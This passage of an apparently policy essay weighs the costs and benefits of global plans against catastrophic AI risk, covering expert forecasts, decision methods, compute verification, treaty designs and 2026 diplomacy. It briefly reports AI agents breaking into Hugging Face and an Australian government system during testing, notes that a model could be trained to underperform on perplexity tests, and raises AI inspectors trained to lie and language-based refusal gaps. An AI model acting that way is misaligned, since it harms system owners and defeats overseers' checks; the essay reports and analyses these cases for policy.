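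Their objection is a strong reason not to treat 3% or 15.2% as a measurement, and not to adopt any policy that depends on the exact figure. It gives much less support to a confident claim that the risk is tiny, which would need the same kind of evidence. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss pooling opinions without false precision by reporting a range instead of a single number. For the five experts, that range would be 0.1% to 50%. This is too wide for the minister to decide whether to take a measure that makes sense only above a 10% risk, but she can see from it that all five experts put the risk at one in a thousand or more.

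## Whether planning is worth its cost when experts disagree

A minister whose experts put the risk of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1% to 50% can still justify a measure if it would be worth taking at 0.1%. Premise 4, that preparation costs less than the loss it averts on average, is therefore easy to defend for some measures, such as a hotline for AI incidents, and hard to defend for others, such as a worldwide halt to training new models.

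### Putting numbers on a plan

A plan is worth its cost if

*p × r × L > C*

As before, p is the chance of a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the plan removes, L is the loss if a catastrophe happens, and C is the plan's cost. C has to include side effects, such as delayed medicines, as well as salaries and equipment.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, will die by 2030 is 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. If a plan would prevent 5% of such catastrophes (r = 5%), it would avert an average of 1% × 5% × 800 million, or 400,000, deaths with rapid progress. With slow progress the average would be 32,000, somewhat fewer than die on American roads in a year.

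These averages don't show that the plan would almost certainly save nobody. Its chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in 2,000 with rapid progress and one in 25,000 with slow progress, so its critics would call it a waste.

Economists compare deaths with costs by working out what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Shulman and Thornley use $7 million per life in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range. About 4% of the deaths would be American. A US government that cared only about its own citizens could therefore justify spending up to about $115 billion on the plan in the rapid case and $9 billion in the slow one. Even the smaller sum is about 900 times the $10 million annual budget the US AI Safety Institute once had.

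The weakest number in this calculation is the 5%, which I made up. Shulman and Thornley have the same difficulty. They estimate a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They think the measures would cut the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would be worth $646 billion to Americans. They defend the 0.1 points mainly by saying it is a low bar. But they set aside at most $10 billion for AI, and by their method that money would pay for itself if it cut the chance of such an event by one in 65,000.

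Cost is one reason a plan might need to be global. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries could split the cost and each gain more than it paid.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, gets a much larger figure. He assumes that the risk of extinction over a decade is 1% and that spending could halve it, and finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. By my calculation from his formula, the best level of spending reaches zero at a risk of about 0.25%, because even the first dollar then does too little good to be worth spending.

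That seems to help the optimists, but it depends on another guess, Jones's assumption that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He also doesn't separate measures by value for money, which varies enormously in practice. A low risk is a reason to drop the expensive measures first.

Governments also can't judge each danger separately. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that averting several catastrophes may not be worth the total cost, even if averting each one would be worth its own cost. For example, a country willing to give up a fifth of its income to prevent any one of six disasters can't give up six-fifths of its income to prevent all six.

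### When the plan itself is the problem

An optimist can accept a pessimist's value of p and still reject the plan by disputing r. This is the optimists' strongest objection, and better forecasts of catastrophe can't resolve it. If r is zero, the plan is useless whether the risk is 0.08% or 50%. If r is −5% rather than 5%, the plan adds to the risk and causes 400,000 deaths on average instead of preventing 400,000. A harmful plan also does more damage the more dangerous AI is, so people who are very worried about AI have the most reason to check that their plan would work.

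Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or, if the pause exempted national security, into military laboratories. Chips and algorithms might meanwhile keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, or that the system for enforcing it could turn into a tyranny.

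The minister may not know whether r is positive. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan removes 10% of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds 5%. On average, the plan would reduce the risk by 4%, so it may still be worthwhile. If states could recognise a harmful plan and drop it before it did any damage, the average reduction would rise to 6%.

Nearly all of Bostrom's dangers come from restricting AI development, which a hotline doesn't do. A hotline could still do some harm if a rival used it to lie, or if officials trusted it and neglected their own defences. But if it costs $50 million up to 2030, then at $7 million per life it only has to save about seven lives on average, anywhere in the world, to be worth the money. Even with the 0.08% estimate, preventing one catastrophe in 90,000 would be enough.

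### What a halt would cost

The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The greatest harm from such a long delay may be lost lives.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, but 500,000 if it is rapid. If a five-year halt delayed that drop in deaths by five years, about 5.5 million more people would die.

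With rapid progress, the median expert also sees a 10% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, which is an expected toll of 80 million deaths. The halt would have to remove about 7% of that risk to prevent as many deaths as it caused. If an optimist expected the same medical progress but put the risk at 2%, the halt would have to remove about 34% of that smaller risk.

This comparison leaves out a lot on both sides. The same experts expect that rapid AI progress would add ten years to American life expectancy by 2100 and raise growth in rich countries to 5% a year in 2050, from about 2% now. A halt might also prevent smaller disasters. The medical gains may not depend on AI as much as the forecasts suggest, since many forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems for the deaths. They also expected life satisfaction to stay about the same however fast AI advanced.

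Bostrom makes the most forceful case against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would extend that to 1,400 by ending ageing. Building it would then raise life expectancy if the chance that it kills everyone, x, is below 97%, since (1 − x) × 1,400 would be greater than 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

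The calculation is correct, but I don't think a government should rely on it. The same calculation would also justify a treatment certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, which almost everybody would consider monstrous. It leaves out future generations and compares building superintelligence now with never building it. When Bostrom allows for delay, he often finds that waiting a few years is best if the initial risk is substantial. He favours moving quickly until AI is nearly capable enough, then perhaps pausing briefly to test it. States could hardly coordinate a pause at such a precise moment without preparation, so his argument supports some planning.

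He also thinks older people should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less time to wait. Haggstrom is 58, but in *Full speed ahead* he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent.

Economists who consider wealth instead of longer lives can reach very different limits on acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask what risk of immediate extinction would be worth taking for economic growth of 30% a year. Their answer depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

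| Risk aversion | Highest extinction risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

If risk aversion is above 1, wealth can only make life so good, and no amount of growth makes up for a substantial risk of losing everything. Most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, and Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5. But they admit that nobody knows whether a number estimated from people's ordinary choices applies to human extinction.

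A halt could also concentrate power, because whoever enforced it would need the authority to inspect and punish anywhere in the world. That is a serious drawback, though power may become more concentrated without a halt too. The median LEAP expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid.

False alarms are another drawback, because people stop listening. Suppose 1,000 AI incidents look alarming, but only ten could lead to catastrophe. A monitoring system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990 would raise 108 alarms, 99 of them false. If each alarm prompted a hotline call, 99 of the calls would be unnecessary. If each alarm halted AI training worldwide, governments would probably stop complying long before there had been 99 false alarms.

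### Which mistake states can undo

States can err by planning for a danger that never comes or by failing to plan for one that does. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues for great caution because "extinction is forever" and suggests developing AI slowly enough to keep existential risk below about 0.001% per century.

Two governments that build a hotline can disconnect it if AI turns out to be harmless, and they lose only what they spent. If they never build one and a crisis comes, they may not have time to set one up.

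The difference is much smaller for a halt. Governments can lift a halt, but they can't bring back a patient who died waiting for a treatment, and they might not be able to dismantle an enforcement agency that had become powerful enough to resist them. A limit of 0.001% per century would also amount to a ban for the foreseeable future, since nobody knows how to show that a risk is that small.

### Four ways to decide

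Maximizing expected value is only one way to choose under uncertainty. The others rely less on probabilities, which makes them attractive when experts disagree so much about what the probabilities are.

| Approach | Incident hotline | Worldwide halt |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Yes, on almost any estimate | Depends on the risk, how much of it the halt removes and the lost benefits |
| Precautionary principle | Yes | Unclear, because a halt is dangerous too |
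| Worst-case reasoning | No preference | Yes, if it is certain to work |
| Tolerable on every expert's view | Yes | No |

An expected value calculation lets anyone see which number they disagree with. But a large enough L can justify almost anything. If we count a million billion possible future people, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion is worth a million lives. Shulman and Thornley warn that such reasoning could lead governments to cut pensions and medical care for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would never accept. They therefore base their argument on the deaths of people alive today.

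Economists had a similar argument about climate change. Martin Weitzman held that some consequences would be so terrible that cost-benefit analysis shouldn't apply, however unlikely they were. According to a column by Ronald Bailey, William Nordhaus objected that this assumes societies would spend unlimited amounts to avoid them. I think Nordhaus is right that they wouldn't. But as *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* points out, a risk can be worth taking without being negligible. A government that accepts a risk for the benefits should therefore still say how large it thinks the risk is.

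The precautionary principle is roughly that people shouldn't do something new until they are reasonably convinced it is safe. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) contrasts it with an "innovation principle", which favours as little regulation as possible. Applied strictly, the precautionary principle can rule out every option, even a worldwide halt to AI, because a halt would also be new and nobody has shown that it is safe.

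The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a well-known critic of strong forms of the principle. But *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports that he accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can determine, if governments choose the cheapest means of achieving it. A hotline easily meets that condition, while a halt meets it only if nothing cheaper would give the same protection. The paper also discusses John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, because regulation would obstruct progress that brings extraordinary benefits. His objection is much stronger against a halt than against a hotline, which would not delay progress.

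Worst-case reasoning means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It can't settle whether to set up the hotline, because AI could kill everyone with or without one, and the method ignores how likely that is. It favours a halt, whatever else is lost, if the halt is certain to prevent extinction. If development could continue in secret, extinction remains possible and the method can't settle whether to halt either. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of methods used in climate economics, says that worst-case reasoning often gives results that are too conservative.

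One more refined method is to minimise regret, meaning the gap between how well we did and how well we could have done. Suppose AI turns out to be either dangerous or safe, and three policies lead to these average losses in invented units:

| Policy | Loss if AI is dangerous | Loss if AI is safe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Cheap preparations | 60 | 1 | 40 |
| Worldwide halt | 20 | 50 | 50 |

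If AI is dangerous, having no plan loses 100 and the best policy loses 20, so the regret from having no plan is 80. Cheap preparations have the smallest maximum regret, which the minister can work out without knowing how likely AI is to be dangerous. They also have the best expected value if that probability is between about 2% and 55%.

But this method doesn't always favour moderation. If every loss in the "dangerous" column were ten times as large, the largest regret would be 400 for cheap preparations and still 50 for a halt. The minister would then have to choose the halt even if she thought the chance of danger was one in a billion. The same can happen with climate policy. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) derived 100 policies, each the best one under a different version of an economic model, and looked for the policy with the smallest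 maximum regret. The search favoured faster cuts.

A less mechanical approach is to look for measures that every serious expert could tolerate, whatever pooled estimate the minister prefers. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends choosing capabilities that are useful in many possible futures or give cheap protection in the most severe ones. It also recommends reviewing the choice whenever agreed warning signs appear, so that governments don't just react to whichever risk is in the news. Sarma and colleagues favour technical expertise, testing and monitoring for similar reasons.

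I think this is the best approach for a first round of planning, because it doesn't require the experts to agree. But it lets any skeptic veto expensive measures. If the danger is as great as the most worried experts believe, cheap measures won't be enough, and the minister will have to go back to estimating p and r.

### How much risk practitioners would accept

The Institute for Security and Technology also asked the 111 American national security practitioners in its survey how much risk they would accept in return for the benefits of US leadership in AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61% thought the probability of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 was at or above their own limit.

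Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% is 34 people. Of those 56 people, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 16% in the same range and 39% in a lower one. Because the answers came in ranges, we can't tell whether the 16% thought the risk was above or below their limit.

The respondents' limits also varied widely. About 35% would accept only a risk of less than 1%, 12% would accept a risk of 20% or more, and 24% were too unsure to name a limit. Two people who both put the risk at 3% could therefore disagree about whether it was acceptable. The 61% shows that many respondents were uncomfortable with the risk, but not that they thought it was high.

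The institute recruited respondents through its professional networks, which may have attracted people already interested in AI risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the subject, supported the work. But 87% of respondents had worked in the US government, and few surveys reach such people. They answered between April 30 and July 15, before the Hugging Face break-in became public, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, so their estimates might be higher now.

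The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 disagrees with most of the 56. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A practitioner could accept that claim and still think the total risk too high, which would be a good reason to want an agreement that slowed both America and its rivals.

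## What a global response would need to address

An agreement that slowed AI development in both America and its rivals would need inspectors who could tell what a rival's data centres were doing, and no such inspection body exists. But a global plan has many other parts, and governments have started on several of them. Premise 5, that a workable plan is possible, may be true of some parts and false of others.

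### Shared evidence and agreed thresholds

States will struggle to agree on a response if each has its own account of the danger. The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel on AI both offer a common account, based mostly on published research. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a brief the panel released on November 22, 2026 encourages countries to test AI systems in their own languages, because models work worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in a creole, an attacker in any country can exploit the difference.

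Neither body can make a company hand over its test results, and much of the best evidence is secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency handles a similar problem by letting inspectors see confidential information that they may not publish. An AI panel could work the same way, but companies would have to trust it not to leak.

States also need to agree on how much danger should trigger action. Guterres told the Security Council on November 24 that states should set common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He didn't say what to measure, and AI companies disagree about that.

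On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The yardstick they suggest is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). If a model gives probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ* to the words that actually come next in a text, its perplexity is

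*(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)*

Suppose a model gives the next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity.

A limit on perplexity would be a single number that is easy to check. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This training can make a model much better at hacking but no better at predicting text. A company near the limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models, or stay under it by training a model to do slightly worse on the test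 texts.

Kaplan works for a competitor, but he led a well-known 2020 study of how text prediction improves as models grow, published Anthropic's own perplexity figures, and offered to collaborate. His objections are strong against using perplexity as a legal limit but weaker against using it as one warning sign among several.

States can know how much computation a training run will use before it starts, but not what the finished model will be able to do. Tests of hacking or biological skill measure something closer to the danger, but they can only be run once the model exists, and they can miss an ability. A sensible plan would use computation to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide what to do next.

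### Testing and incident reports

The British government tests frontier models before and after release. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the US and Chinese governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Governments can share methods much more easily than results, because results could reveal a weapon or a weakness.

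Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A plan covering only released models would have missed that incident, and would miss any model a company built only for its own research. States would have to require some checks before a company uses a powerful model internally.

Incident reporting has a similar gap, because no international rule specifies who must tell a government that a foreign company's AI has entered its computers, or how quickly. OpenAI said that in June 2026 one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The company found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records.

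Guterres said in Bridgetown that more openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua. In aviation, a near collision can reveal the same faulty procedure as a crash. To encourage honest reports, the United States lets pilots report their mistakes confidentially and shields many of them from penalties. An AI company that expected a lawsuit after every report would have good reason to define "near miss" very narrowly.

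### Protecting models and their targets

Theft of a model's weights can undo almost every other safeguard. Companies mostly set their own security standards, and states have not agreed on a common one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state needs only one previously unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone to spy on most AI companies. A shared standard could specify who may copy the weights, how many people must approve, and how fast data may leave the building, but it would not address open-weight models.

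A global response also has to protect likely targets. Cybersecurity agencies already publish warnings, but small hospitals and schools need money and staff to act on them. Some DNA suppliers screen their orders, and the rest need to do the same. These measures are the easiest parts of a plan to justify because they also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Defences may not be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that people might eventually secure all critical computer systems, but expect a period before then when AI can attack unsecured ones. They doubt that defenders could ever keep up with some biological weapons. Their argument shows that defence can't replace every other measure, though it gives no reason to neglect defence.

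### Who declares an emergency

An emergency procedure must specify who declares an emergency and what everyone must do in response. No international body has that job for AI. The UN Security Council could take it on, but the United States and China each have a veto, and an AI emergency is likely to start in one of those two countries.

The World Health Organization offers another model. Its director-general can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts. In January 2020 the committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the declaration came a week later. A week's delay would often be too long for AI, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to break into a hardened test network. States could instead agree in advance on steps that start automatically, such as requiring a company to cut off a runaway agent's internet access, save its records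 and warn the owners of the systems it has reached. A committee could later decide on anything more drastic.

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but in mid-November EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff it, which incidents the two countries would report or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

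If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power company during a test, Chinese officials could see an intrusion from the United States and start preparing to retaliate. A hotline call from US officials within the hour might stop them, but only if the US officials knew what had happened. In July, OpenAI took days longer than its victim to understand its own incident. The hotline therefore depends on a domestic rule requiring companies to monitor their agents and report quickly.

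### What inspectors could count

The hardest part of a global plan to develop is a way to slow AI development. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres warned in September that isolated, unverifiable pauses would not solve the problem. Each country needs evidence that the others have slowed down too, and the first source of that evidence is chips.

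Scher and colleagues propose limits on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times that much computation to train.

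Checking the limits would take several steps:

1. Count the new chips. Only a few factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could track them from the production line.
2. Find the old ones. Governments would combine sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and spying, because thousands of unregistered chips are dangerous however many registered ones exist.
3. Put them where inspectors can see them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.
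4. Find out what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have to tell whether a data centre is training a new model or running an existing one for customers.
5. Check the methods. Permitted training runs could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar one would suggest secret research.

Inspectors would need to be present all the time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in 28 hours, assuming each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic. An inspector who visited once a month could see chatbots answering customers each time and miss a forbidden run every weekend.

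Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will eventually reduce the need for permanent inspectors. The technology is at an early stage, and a chip's owner could refuse to install the software it needs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, so that no person sees its secrets. They call the idea speculative. Each side would also have to trust that the other hadn't trained the AI inspector to lie, which is close to the problem the inspections are meant to solve.

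### What would escape them

The limit of 16 chips is well chosen for today's methods. At the speed above, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. But someone could spread 1,600 chips over 100 sites and connect them through the internet, as researchers have already done with smaller models. Even if slow connections wasted 90% of their computing power, the chips would reach the upper threshold in about ten weeks. They would use about 2 megawatts of electricity in total, less than many factories use.

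Better algorithms are a greater problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years of research, a developer could match a model at the upper limit with a hundredth of the computation. The training run would then fall below the lower limit, where there is no monitoring, and 16 chips could finish it in about a week.

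This is why the draft agreement also restricts research, which its authors call "normally a bad idea". They expect inspections to work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors can interview these people, though they can't inspect ideas directly. But the number of skilled people would matter much less if AI systems could do the research.

Counting training runs also doesn't control models that already exist. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once someone has trained a dangerous model, or one that can automate much of AI research, states must control its use as well as new training. In August 2026, AI was completing 26% of Anthropic's internal research with only high-level supervision. A halt that started now would probably have to include rules about how companies use their existing models, and compliance with those rules is much harder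 to check than the number of chips in a building.

American policy may also be making chips harder to count. In mid-November the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in other countries. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said China had ordered few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply chain. He thinks China is many years behind, but if it catches up, inspectors will have to track chips from factories that only China controls.

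Verification could work quite well against large, conventional training runs for a few years, as long as inspectors have constant access. It would be much less reliable against small projects that use new methods.

### What happens to a cheat

Inspectors can expose a secret violation, but they can't stop a government that expels them and trains a model openly. A country with 100,000 H100s could exceed the upper limit a hundredfold in 12 days, while economic sanctions usually take months to have much effect.

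States could lengthen those 12 days by destroying chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild. They prefer to accept a greater risk of cheating and keep the chips, so that people can keep using existing AI. This is probably the only version that states might accept, but it leaves the coalition to respond to cheating with sanctions, which are too slow, or military threats, which are too dangerous.

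### Three designs

The draft agreement comes from MIRI, Nate Soares's institute. Its two main rivals take very different approaches to enforcement. One is by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The other, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), comes from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation.

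| | Scher and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Cass-Beggs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A council, at first only the US and China | Each state for itself | A council of member states, advised by scientists |
| Frontier development | Stops, possibly for decades | Continues, unless a rival finds it threatening | The riskiest permitted work moves to a joint laboratory |
| Response to a violation | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Sabotage | A body that settles disputes |
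| Other countries | Join for security and access to AI | Help keep chips from terrorists | Share in benefits and decisions |

The draft agreement assumes that superintelligence would be too dangerous to build with anything like current methods, that building it will keep requiring many chips, and that the United States and China could get nearly every other country to join. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is worried enough to agree. They believe leaders would act if they understood the danger, but many experts who understand the arguments still put the risk far lower. The main objection is that the agreement would hold back medical and economic progress and give governments a power to monitor researchers that they could abuse.

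Hendrycks and colleagues think such a halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities it forbids. They propose deterrence instead. If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first through spying and secret tampering, then through open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by bombing data centres. Expecting this, each state would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying a data centre for protection would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and hackers or disloyal employees could still reach it.

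The scheme assumes that states can recognise a dangerous project in time and disable it. One advantage is that it needs no treaty. The main objection is that a mistake could start a war. Suppose a government watches 20 ordinary data centres in a rival country and, for each one, has a 5% chance per year of mistaking it for a bid for dominance. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one within a year is 64%. If inspections cut the 5% to 0.5%, the chance of at least one mistake falls to about 10%.

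Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also want inspections, clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, and data centres far from cities. They want companies to guard their models against terrorists, but this conflicts with deterrence, which works only if rival states can still get in. Better security would make sabotage harder, which would make bombing relatively more attractive.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that states first agree on broad aims and then negotiate protocols on specific problems, starting with public safety. Low-risk AI would need no international rules. Developers of riskier systems would need a licence, only a joint international laboratory could develop very risky ones, and nobody could build AI that posed an extreme risk until there were adequate safeguards.

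This assumes that regulators can tell how dangerous a system is before anyone builds it, and that the leading powers would hand their most valuable technology to a shared laboratory. The strongest objection is that international agreements can take too long. States agreed on a climate framework convention in 1992, and the first binding limits on emissions under it took effect in 2005. The ozone convention led to the Montreal Protocol in two years, but the protocol covered a handful of chemicals for which industry was developing substitutes.

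The designs differ, but all of them, even the one based on sabotage, require somebody to know where the advanced chips are and what they are used for. Governments could therefore fund research on verification before choosing a design.

### A voice for countries without frontier AI

Countries that will never build a frontier model can still determine whether a plan works, because companies could move chips and researchers to any state that doesn't join. These countries also have an interest in the rules. According to allAfrica, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's July dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

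At the Bridgetown summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. The switch would let a country stop using a product that had become dangerous. It wouldn't keep out an agent operating from abroad, so for most attacks the right to compensation would be more useful.

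Several proposals would also spread AI's benefits. Guterres wants a global fund for building AI capacity, and participants in Bridgetown suggested regional pools of AI chips. Cass-Beggs and colleagues discuss a promise by AI companies to give away profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world output. They think companies and governments would accept such promises more readily before any company has made such profits. But AI models are of little use to people who are offline, and in 2023 only 37% of people in Africa used the internet.

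China has been faster than the UN to offer something concrete. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China also promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organisation as a way to shape the rules from outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing. The organisation could give poorer countries more influence or leave the world with two sets of standards.

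### Where diplomacy stands

In September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues. States have so far agreed mostly on principles and meetings.

Guterres worded his November 23 request in two ways. According to allAfrica, he called on states to "begin discussions" on a framework. *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), in The Express Tribune, quotes him asking them to develop one within the next year, with independent and credible oversight. States could easily begin discussions, but developing such a framework in a year would be extremely ambitious. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will pass to his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke.

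The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reports. That would help more countries test AI for themselves, but it would not restrain the companies that build frontier models.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on November 9, comes closer to doing so. Its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta were not among the original signatories.

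By the Bridgetown summit, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders as signatories. He wants access to markets to depend on accepting the principles. That would give the call force, since Google and Meta could hardly ignore a rule that covered the European Union. But Washington is likely to resist harder as the penalty for refusing grows.

No global limit on frontier AI can work without the United States and China, and they have talked more in 2026 than their public statements suggest. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. When they agreed on the incident channel later that month, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News.

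Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination to prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026). Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. The positions are closer than they sound, because a government can reject global rules and still make a private arrangement with its main rival.

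The clearest result from Shenzhen concerns military AI. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he described the rule as covering "major" military actions, which is much narrower. An AI-controlled drone that picks out a single truck might break the broad version but not the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

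Even the broad version might have changed little in Minab, if a human did make the final decision on American strikes. A useful rule would have to specify how much time and information that person needs. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, since satellites can't show whether an officer read a report before approving a strike.

Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Even without settling their larger disputes, they could use that meeting to name the people who will answer the incident channel and list a few events that each side must report.

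### What both camps could accept

Optimists such as Narayanan and Kapoor already support incident reports, early warning and international cooperation, while LeCun favours proper safety standards. Experts who fear extinction want all of these measures and more. The two groups' likely positions on each part of a plan suggest where states could start.

| Part of a plan | Acceptable to both? | Likely dispute |
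|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Yes | How much companies must reveal |
| Danger thresholds | As triggers for testing | Whether crossing one should stop development |
| Testing and incident reports | Yes | Models that companies use only internally |
| Security of model weights | For closed models | Limits on open-weight releases |
| Cyber and biological defence | Yes | Whether it is enough |
| Emergency procedures | For alerts and containment | Power to order a worldwide halt |
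| Slowing development | No | Almost everything except research on verification |
| Enforcement | For reporting and security rules | Sanctions or force to uphold a halt |
| Voice and benefits for other countries | Yes | Who pays, and whether the UN leads |

Premise 5 is sound for most parts of a global response that both camps could accept. Governments know how to run a hotline, screen DNA orders and share test results, and the remaining obstacles are mainly money, secrecy and diplomatic effort. The premise is unproven for slowing development, because inspectors would need technology that doesn't exist yet and access that neither superpower has offered.

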